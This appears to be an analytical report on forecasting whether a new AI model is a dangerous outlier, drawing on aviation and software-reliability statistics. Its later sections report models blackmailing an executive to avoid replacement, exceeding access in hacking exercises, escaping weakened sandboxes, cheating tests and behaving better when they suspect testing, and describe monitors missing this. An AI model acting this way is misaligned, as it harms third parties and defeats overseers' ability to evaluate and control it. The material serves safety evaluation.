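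A new model can also be compared with models that people use for the same purpose, because the harm a model can do depends partly on its use. A mediocre model that controls a hospital's drug orders could do more harm than a brilliant one that writes poems. But users often find new uses for a model after release. One coding agent may also be far more reckless than the others, and knowing that a new model will write code doesn't help predict whether it will be the reckless one.

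A regulator could also go by the developer's reputation. Downer argues that the FAA's staff don't understand every new system well enough to judge it, so they end up judging the people who build the aircraft. In 1992 there were about 11 authorised industry engineers for every member of the FAA's certification staff. But reputation would not have singled out the MAX, since Boeing also built its very safe predecessor.

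The base rate of dangerous outliers can vary widely depending on which models the new one is compared with. Suppose the new model is a coding agent. Of 12 equally capable rivals, one was a dangerous outlier, which gives a base rate of 8%. Of five earlier models trained in the same way, two were outliers, which gives 40%. Of 25 earlier coding agents, one was, which gives 4%.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to the most similar cases. If the regulator gives 50% of the weight to training, 30% to capability and 20% to use, the estimate is 23%. If it swaps the training and use weights, the estimate falls to 12.5%. Weighting is reasonable, but the regulator still has to judge which similarities matter, and all of these figures are unreliable because the samples are small.

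It is more useful to ask what would explain the gap. In this example, the 40% matters only if something about the training method makes models dangerous. The regulator could ask what went wrong with the two outliers and whether the new model has the same fault. It would have helped to compare the MAX with other automatic systems that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one bad sensor. Such a group is usually too small for statistics, but engineers can use it to decide what to test.

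### Whether aircraft are a fair comparison

Downer doubts that other industries can copy aviation's success, and uses nuclear reactors to explain why. In 2011 there were only about 400 working commercial reactors, with very different designs. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have had only about a tenth of the operating time needed to show the reliability their regulator requires. AI models provide at least as much experience to learn from as airliners do, but a new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter as much as the differences between reactors. That experience is much less helpful if it comes from models that couldn't do what the new one can.

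A further difficulty is that identical copies of an AI model can all meet the trigger for a flaw at once. All 737 MAX aircraft had the same flaw in MCAS, but it caused a crash only when a sensor failed on a particular aircraft. Suppose a model deletes files whenever it reads a certain sentence. It might complete 100 million tasks safely, but those tasks would not be independent trials of the flaw. If somebody then posted the sentence on a popular website, thousands of copies could delete files that afternoon.

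On the other hand, a flaw like this is easier to reproduce than an air crash. Once someone finds the sentence that triggers it, testers can try it on a copy of the model without risking anybody's files. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also switch it off, much as regulators ground a fleet, but it can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

For estimating deliberate misuse, the record of software that attackers have targeted is probably a better reference class than aviation statistics, which are of little use. Even if Boeing's accident counts included hijackings, they would be little help in identifying dangerous designs, because a hijacker can do terrible damage with almost any large airliner. Criminals who use AI have more reason to choose the model that helps them most. They also keep trying new requests until one works, whereas accidental hazards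 such as bird strikes don't adapt to an engine's weaknesses.

AI models also change more after release. A developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards within weeks, so a forecast made at release may soon be out of date. The redesign of the MAX caused a similar problem for its accident rate. The solution is to treat each major change as a new case with its own record, although each record will then be shorter.

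AI models are also adopted much faster than airliners. Boeing had delivered 387 MAXs to 48 airlines and leasing companies before the grounding, according to Fortune (2019). A popular AI model may have more conversations in a day than those planes made flights in 22 months. Fast adoption helps developers notice frequent, visible harms, because they soon have enough data. But it also means a model may reach millions of people before anyone has investigated the first warning of a rare disaster. Airliners enter service gradually because they take time to build, whereas developers would have to choose to release a model to a few users first, which they could do.

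Finally, there is no agreed definition of an AI accident. Boeing's definition of an aircraft accident covers death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time people board to fly and the time they leave. An injury counts as fatal if the person dies within 30 days. The definition also has rules for dents and burst tyres. For AI, nobody has settled whether it counts as an accident if a chatbot gives bad medical advice and the user dies a month later. Without such rules, two developers could report very different accident rates for equally safe models.

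Aviation's definitions are also partly arbitrary, as the A350 collision in Tokyo showed, but everyone uses the same ones. AI companies could start by counting harms that are easy to recognise, such as deleted files or unauthorised logins. They could then compare ordinary failures, but the count would miss the worst outcomes.

The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues warn in *The Uniqueness Trap* that people are too quick to think their own project is unique. They asked managers about 219 IT projects, and the managers considered 59 of them highly unusual. A larger database contained a precedent for each of the 59 in the same organisation or industry. Installing ordinary software is a much easier case than releasing a more capable AI model, so this result is a reason to look for precedents but doesn't prove that good ones exist.

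AI regulators could combine records from other fields, using aviation for design flaws and computer security for misuse. Planners of fusion power stations take this approach because they have no working stations to learn from. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), they use records from fission plants, space missions and large scientific facilities, despite doubts about how well those records apply to fusion.

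A regulator could also copy a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations in 2004, when no other country had carried out such a programme. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that he used cost risks from roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, planning to revise the figure as better evidence arrived. For AI, a regulator should treat aviation's 4% as a rough starting point rather than a minimum, because the true share of dangerous outliers could be higher or lower. It could be higher because AI models change faster than airliners and most face no certification. But a serious design flaw in an airliner can easily kill everyone on board, while many flaws in a chatbot merely annoy people, so the share could also be lower.

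## How far tests can change the estimate

A developer also tests each new model before releasing it, and the result changes the estimate given by the base rate. Suppose that 1 release in 20 is a dangerous outlier, close to the rough 4% for airliners, and that a test flags 80% of outliers and 10% of ordinary models. Out of 1,000 releases, the test would flag 40 of the 50 outliers and 95 of the 950 ordinary models. A flagged model would have about a 30% chance of being an outlier (40 out of 135), and a model that passed would have a 1.2% chance (10 out of 865).

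Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds that a model is an outlier are 1 to 19. The test flags outliers eight times as often as ordinary models, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 19. A pass multiplies the original odds by 0.22, because 20% of outliers pass and 90% of ordinary models do.

The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Base rate | Outliers flagged | Ordinary models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is an outlier | Chance that a passed model is an outlier |
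|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% | 3.4% |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% makes a flag much more informative but barely affects what a pass means. A pass is very reassuring only if the test misses few outliers. The miss rate is the hardest number to measure, because developers have plenty of ordinary models on which to count false alarms but few known outliers. If a test flagged four out of five known outliers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99.5%. With a 5% base rate, the chance that a passed model is an outlier would then be anywhere from 4% to 0.03%. At 4%, a pass barely lowers the estimate from the base rate. The known outliers are also the ones that somebody noticed, so they may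 be easier to detect than the rest.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

A developer can also estimate a failure rate directly, by running many realistic conversations and counting the failures. If there are no failures in n conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

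The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − q)^n if each trial fails with probability q. This chance falls to 5% when n times q is about 3. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations cause serious harm, a developer therefore needs about 30 million conversations without serious harm. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20 million would meet this standard but have only a 22% chance of passing the test.

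The rule gives an upper limit on the rate of harm, not a best guess, so a limit of 10% after 30 clean conversations doesn't mean we should expect harm in one conversation out of ten. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as estimates can lead to bad decisions, and recommends including prior knowledge in the estimate.

For common harms, the amount of testing needed is manageable. In the earlier example of agents that delete files, the dangerous agent did so ten times per million tasks and an ordinary one did so once. A developer could rule out the dangerous rate if an agent completed 300,000 tasks without a deletion, which an ordinary agent would have a 74% chance of doing.

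Even 30 million conversations are feasible if they are short. If each takes a minute, 10,000 copies of a model could finish them in about two days. But 30 million jobs that last three weeks each would take the same 10,000 copies about 170 years.

Researchers have looked for ways to measure rare failures with fewer trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on maths problems at a scale of a million trials. Even when a model made no mistakes, the study could only show that its error rate was below 5.3 per million, at a confidence level stricter than 95%. One way to reduce the number of trials needed is to test more of the cases that are likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this partway through an answer, by making extra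 copies of half-written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead. They measure how likely each test question is to produce a bad response, then use the worst questions to predict what will happen when people ask many more. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. If that held for the example above, testers could use 30,000 questions instead of 30 million. But all these methods need testers to specify the failure in advance.

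Failures that nobody has thought of need a different approach. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't found. If new species keep turning up, there are probably many more to find. The researchers took about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They then simulated a developer who tests until it is 95% confident that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session is below 10%. The developer needed about 3,000 sessions on average, even though 10% is a very lenient target.

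Li and colleagues also assumed at first that the developer could always tell whether a session had failed. When a cheap automatic judge did most of the checking, the developer needed only about 900 reliable labels instead of 3,000, but had to run almost 9,000 sessions to allow for the judge's mistakes.

For a task with several steps, the risk that remains after a clean test record also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and testers start an agent at each step ten times and it always fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts at individual steps the agent could then make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. With 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only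 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Aviation's strictest limit on failure rates is far too low to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so to see a single failure, engineers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

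Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, then extrapolate to predict when it will be low enough. Butler and Finelli did this for six experimental programs and found that exposing the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Common bugs show up early, so the bugs that remain are increasingly rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a bug can also introduce a new one, and showing that it hasn't would require another long run without failures.

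Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident someone with no prior opinion about a system should be after it runs without a failure. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s), so the system has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 such hours, its chance of lasting another million is only 0.1%. In one of their examples, a 1,000-hour test raises an engineer's estimate of the chance that the system will last a million hours from 46% to only 50%.

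A good record with earlier products adds only modest confidence in a new one. If a company's method has produced n successful systems out of n, and we had no opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. They concluded that combining such a record with a long test without failures would raise confidence somewhat, but not nearly enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

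In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about 20 years and thought their basic message still held. They wrote that any numerical limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and that some readers were wrong to believe they had set one for all software. Computers had become so cheap that engineers could simulate much longer tests, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program judging the results recognised every failure.

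AI developers are in much the same position. They can generate 30 million conversations, but they can't easily tell whether those conversations resemble real use and whether the judge would detect failures such as subtly dangerous medical advice. If the judge misses half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many conversations to support the same claim. More conversations won't help with a kind of harm that the judge never detects.

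Even a small doubt of this sort can outweigh a very low measured rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, considers an expert who believes that a failure rate is below y but sees a probability x of being wrong. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next use is x + y − xy. If a developer is 99% sure that its model fails less than once in 10 million conversations, the worst case is just over 1%, almost all of it from the doubt. Halving the doubt would therefore roughly halve the result, while a tenfold lower measured rate would hardly change it. The formula is very pessimistic, because it assumes that the model always fails if the expert is wrong.

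One practical response is to require less of the software. Bishop and colleagues describe how British regulators assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. After the regulators licensed the plant, extensive realistic testing supported the one-in-1,000 claim.

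### The argument that a design has no serious fault

Some engineers reply that a system can be reliable for a very long time because it has no serious fault. If p is the chance that it has none, and q is the chance that a faulty system fails on any given use, the chance of surviving n uses is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n. The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the chance of survival never falls below p.

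Suppose a faulty airliner would crash once in 10,000 flights. The table compares a design that certainly has such a fault with one that has a 10% chance of having it.

| Flights | Chance of no crash if p = 0 | Chance of no crash if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 10 million | Practically zero | 90% |

Flights without a crash also make it more likely that the design is sound. In this example, 10,000 of them would raise p from 90% to 96%.

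In practice, nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the value that makes the forecast worst. That value is neither very high nor very low, because tests would already have exposed a fault with a very high q, and one with a very low q would cause few failures. With p at 90% and 1,000 clean test flights, their method gives at least a 92% chance of surviving the next 10,000 flights. If those succeed, the chance of surviving another 11,000 is at least 97%.

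Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this explains how aircraft certification can work. A manufacturer might make about 1,000 test flights, while the A320 series had already made over 62 million flights in service. The tests can support a forecast for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, but not for the whole life of the fleet. Each period without failures then supports a forecast for a longer one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar plans for releasing self-driving cars in stages. The same reasoning supports releasing an AI model to a few users first.

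All of this depends on good reason to believe that p is high. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence. The same organisation may have built a series of similar products that ran for years without showing a fault, or its checks may have a record of catching nearly all faults. They think the approach suits simple products best, and admit that few companies have collected the necessary data. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers to consider 100 systems that met a given part of the software standard, and estimate how many would ever fail because of a flaw in that area. The answers would then be compared with the record.

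A p of 99% may be reasonable for a single, simple aircraft system, but it is too high for a whole airliner. On the loose definition used earlier, about 9% of jet types had a serious design problem within three years, and flaws such as the 737's rudder took decades to appear. A system can also meet its specification and still be unsafe. MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design was faulty. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) expected aircraft systems to interact more and more, which may make such faults harder to rule out.

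A single failure caused by the design reduces p to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the argument, because the normal response to such a failure is to withdraw the product until engineers have fixed the fault or shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. By this reasoning, the Lion Air crash invalidated the case for the MAX, and only the FAA's forecast remained to justify further flights.

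For a general-purpose AI model, p is close to zero if a "fault" means any input that would make it do something seriously harmful. People can ask it almost anything, and nobody can check its billions of internal numbers against a specification. A high p is more plausible for narrower claims. For example, a model that cannot write working attack code will not hack a bank, however many people ask. But users may later draw out abilities that the tests missed. Developers can also put simple software around the model, such as a program that blocks it from deleting files without a person's approval. Engineers could inspect that program thoroughly, and the program's safety wouldn't depend on how the model behaves.

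### Tests that share a blind spot

Running several tests can catch outliers that a single test misses. If the tests are independent and each is as accurate as the one at the start of this section, passing five of them lowers the chance that a model is an outlier from the 5% base rate to about 1 in 35,000.

Now suppose one outlier in ten passes every test, perhaps because it can detect tests and behaves well during them. Each test still flags 80% of outliers overall.

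| Tests passed | Chance of an outlier if the tests are independent | Chance if 10% of outliers look ordinary to every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.52% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.52% |

Once a model has passed two tests, passing more barely changes the estimate, because most of the remaining outliers can't be detected by any of the tests. Extra tests also produce more false alarms. With five tests, 41% of ordinary models would fail at least one.

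Software engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and vote once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 1 in 100.

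In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another probably will too. AI tests could have the same problem even if different organisations write them. If they all use invented companies and implausibly convenient evidence of fraud, a model that recognises one as a test may recognise the rest.

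Repeated trials within a single test can also all miss the same failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software whose failures may come in clusters, as when a sudden change in road conditions causes a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. A long run without failures might then mean only that the difficult conditions never arose. The earlier example of a model that deletes files when it reads a certain sentence is an extreme case of this. Salako and Zhao found that someone who starts with too little confidence in a system, and who allows for clustering in the most cautious way, can eventually become less confident as trials without failures accumulate.

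A developer with a limited budget should therefore choose a weaker test with a different blind spot over another strong test of the same kind. In the example above, passing an eleventh test of the same kind would leave the chance that the model is an outlier at 0.52%. Passing a test based on different evidence would reduce it to 0.29%, even if that test flagged only half of the hidden outliers and 10% of ordinary models.

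## What pre-release tests reveal about differences between AI models

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, had shown about as little misaligned behaviour in automated tests as the earlier Opus 4.8. By September the company was calling Mythos 5 an apparent outlier. (Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards, for general release.) Mythos 5 is a well-documented case of a model that behaved much worse than its peers, though nearly all the evidence comes from tests rather than ordinary use. The case is therefore useful for checking what a regulator could have learned before release day.

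### The signals available before a release

A regulator could draw on at least six kinds of evidence.

| Signal | What it could reveal about an outlier | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | The model can do damage that earlier ones couldn't | Equally capable models can behave very differently |
| Propensity tests | It oversteps its instructions more often than its peers | Testers cover only situations they have thought of, and the model may recognise a test |
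| Outside evaluators' reports | The developer missed a problem or played it down | Evaluators may have little access, or see an early version |
| Staff concerns | Someone has noticed a specific fault | Outsiders rarely hear of them, and sound models worry people too |
| Changes in training | There is a reason to expect new behaviour | Developers keep the details secret, and the effects are hard to predict |
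| The developer's record | Its earlier forecasts were careless or too optimistic | The same company can build both safe and dangerous models |

Capability scores are the easiest to compare. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic test on 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. A regulator could conclude from these scores that Mythos 5.2 would be more useful to a hacker, but could not tell whether it would break into anything unasked.

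Outside reports can fill some gaps, but the evaluators often see less than the developer does. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. It had ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and it recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. It tested an early version, which may have differed from the released model. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

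A model is sometimes released without a report from a particular outside evaluator. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Another outside tester caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a weakness in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

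Staff may notice a problem before any formal test reveals it, as Convair's engineers did with the DC-10's cargo door. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 drew on an interview with an Anthropic researcher. For a later investigation, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR. Such arrangements are the most practical way for a regulator to hear employees' concerns early, but they depend on the developer's consent.

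Knowing what changed in training gives a regulator reasons to look harder. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting grading influence the model's written reasoning. The second problem matters because a model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that explains what it does. But it is hard to forecast a model's behaviour from such a list. After Mythos 5 misbehaved, Anthropic searched its training data and models back to the Claude 4 series and could not find a single root cause. An outsider with less information would hardly have done better in advance.

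A developer's track record is a weak guide to how any one of its models will behave. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

### Putting several models in the same situation

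A propensity test is most informative when several models face the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from different developers. Each model managed email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The test exposed a weakness shared by these five companies' models, so it could not have identified any one of the five models as a dangerous outlier.

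AISI's comparison a year later did separate the models, although the institute had set out to measure how well they could hack. It asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Across 122 runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. These actions occurred in ten runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and they affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges.

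Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, while the other six models together did so in one run out of 79. If all runs had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance that Mythos 5 would have at least nine of the ten bad runs was about 1 in 3,000. Luck is a poor explanation, even allowing for the fact that we singled out Mythos 5 because it did worst. Differences in the tasks each model received could still explain some of the gap.

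Anthropic ran two further comparisons. The first followed an incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a hacking exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database. Anthropic simulated the situation and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. The second comparison used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model's actions, and measured the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec covers the sandbox results.

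| Test | Mythos 5 | Comparison models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking exercises | 21% | 1.3% (six models together) | 16 |
| Anthropic's replication of the incident | About 80% | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) | 3 |
| Weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | 12 |

Mythos 5 did worst on all three tests, but the size of the gap varies from threefold to sixteenfold. With a tenfold threshold, it would count as a dangerous outlier on only two of them. All three tests measure misbehaviour under temptation, not the rate of serious harm in use.

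The comparison models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 came out after the incidents, when Anthropic had already updated its training, so part of the twelvefold gap may reflect progress rather than Mythos 5 being unusual for its time. The replication has a different bias because Anthropic built it around a situation in which Mythos 5 had already failed, which probably makes the other models look better by comparison.

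Weaker abilities don't explain the low scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test it covers. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to read much into. Anthropic would need more than 100,000 scenarios per model to detect it reliably, but a few dozen would be enough to distinguish 39% from 3%.

UK AISI has also compared how often different developers' models cheat in its tests, using an automatic monitor to detect attempts. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts, which could also change how the models rank. For example, if one model cheats openly in 10% of runs and another cheats subtly in 20%, a monitor that catches all of the open cheating but only a quarter of the subtle cheating would give rates of 10% and 5%, making the first model appear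 to cheat more often.

### Whether the high figure meant danger in use

Mythos 5's behaviour was probably more than an artefact of testing. During the incident it kept writing that it was in a simulation, which would partly excuse its behaviour if it had really concluded this from the evidence. To check, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited what it saw. When the signs of a real network were clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

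AISI reached a similar conclusion with its own replications. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been an extreme case of a common fault.

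However, someone had told the model to hack, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated.

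These results are very hard to convert into a rate of harm per task. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is about one per 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to reach a real system. In AISI's exercises, where it did have the opportunity, Mythos 5 overstepped about one time in five. The rate in real use depends mainly on how often customers create similar conditions, which the tests don't measure.

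Mythos 5 was very likely more prone to harmful behavior than its peers, but the tests don't show whether its customers were in more danger.

### When anyone could have known

A regulator deciding in June would have seen almost none of this evidence. The system card rated the risk from misalignment as "very low", and on June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had called it "low". Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30. AISI published its report on August 4, and Anthropic's August risk report raised the rating to "low". The 39% figure became public only in November, five months after the release.

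Even the July disclosure was too reassuring. In it, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the rules. Lockheed left a similar gap when it tested the Electra aircraft for flutter only with undamaged engine mountings. AISI's most striking case of cheating also came from an exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. Developers could break some of their own tests on purpose, as Anthropic now does.

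Reading the transcripts of existing tests more closely might also have helped. All four incidents happened in exercises of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. If Mythos 5's run took place before June, the strongest evidence against the model was already in a transcript that nobody had examined closely enough. Finding it would not have been easy, since Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

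### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026: *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

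The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 may reflect a higher standard as much as a worse model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it. A few months earlier, OpenAI might have released a model with GPT-6.1's scores.

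Nobody can check whether OpenAI was right, because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra. Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. If doctors check a test's results in only some patients, they can't work out how accurate the test is.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test would block 135 and let through 10 of the 50 outliers. Suppose instead that only about 12 of the 1,000 models are outliers and that the test is worthless, blocking 135 models at random. About 10 outliers would again be among the 865 released models, so an observer who sees only what happens after release couldn't tell whether the test was excellent or useless.

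OpenAI could run the shelved model on recorded conversations, a form of deployment simulation, and publish how it compares with the versions OpenAI released. The comparison would show a little about the model, but not how people might have misused it.

Holding the model back could be sensible even if it was probably safe. In the same example, a blocked model has only a 30% chance of being an outlier, but the delay is worth it if releasing an outlier would do more than about 3.4 times as much harm as the delay. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so users perhaps waited a month for a better model, and an outlier wouldn't have to be very harmful to justify that wait.

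### When the model suspects a test

AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Pogorelec's account of the release adds that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

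Two models with identical propensities can get different test scores if one suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose both misbehave in 40% of runs when they don't suspect a test and in 3% when they do. If the first is suspicious in half of its runs and the second in 96%, the first will misbehave in 21.5% of runs overall and the second in 4.5%, which makes the second look almost five times as safe.

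There is some evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can matter this much. In a version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. The gap doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because whatever led the model to call a scenario real may also have affected its behaviour.

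A tester could look only at the runs without suspicion, but at AISI's figure, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 of them. If the model behaved well in all 40, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at about 7%, more than twice Mythos 5.2's 3.1% in the weakened sandbox. Those 40 runs might also be the ones that tempted the model least.

A model may behave more carefully if it infers that testers are grading its conduct, but less carefully if it infers that the computers it is attacking are simulated. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate could therefore overstate how often they would take such actions on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also stated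 that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

This leaves the improvement since Mythos 5 uncertain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Anthropic has some evidence for its view that training helped. When it added more alignment training in an experiment, biased reasoning fell on a test that it had kept out of training. Under the assumptions above, suspicion of being tested could explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% only if it were nearly absent in one model and nearly universal in the other. Both explanations are probably partly true.

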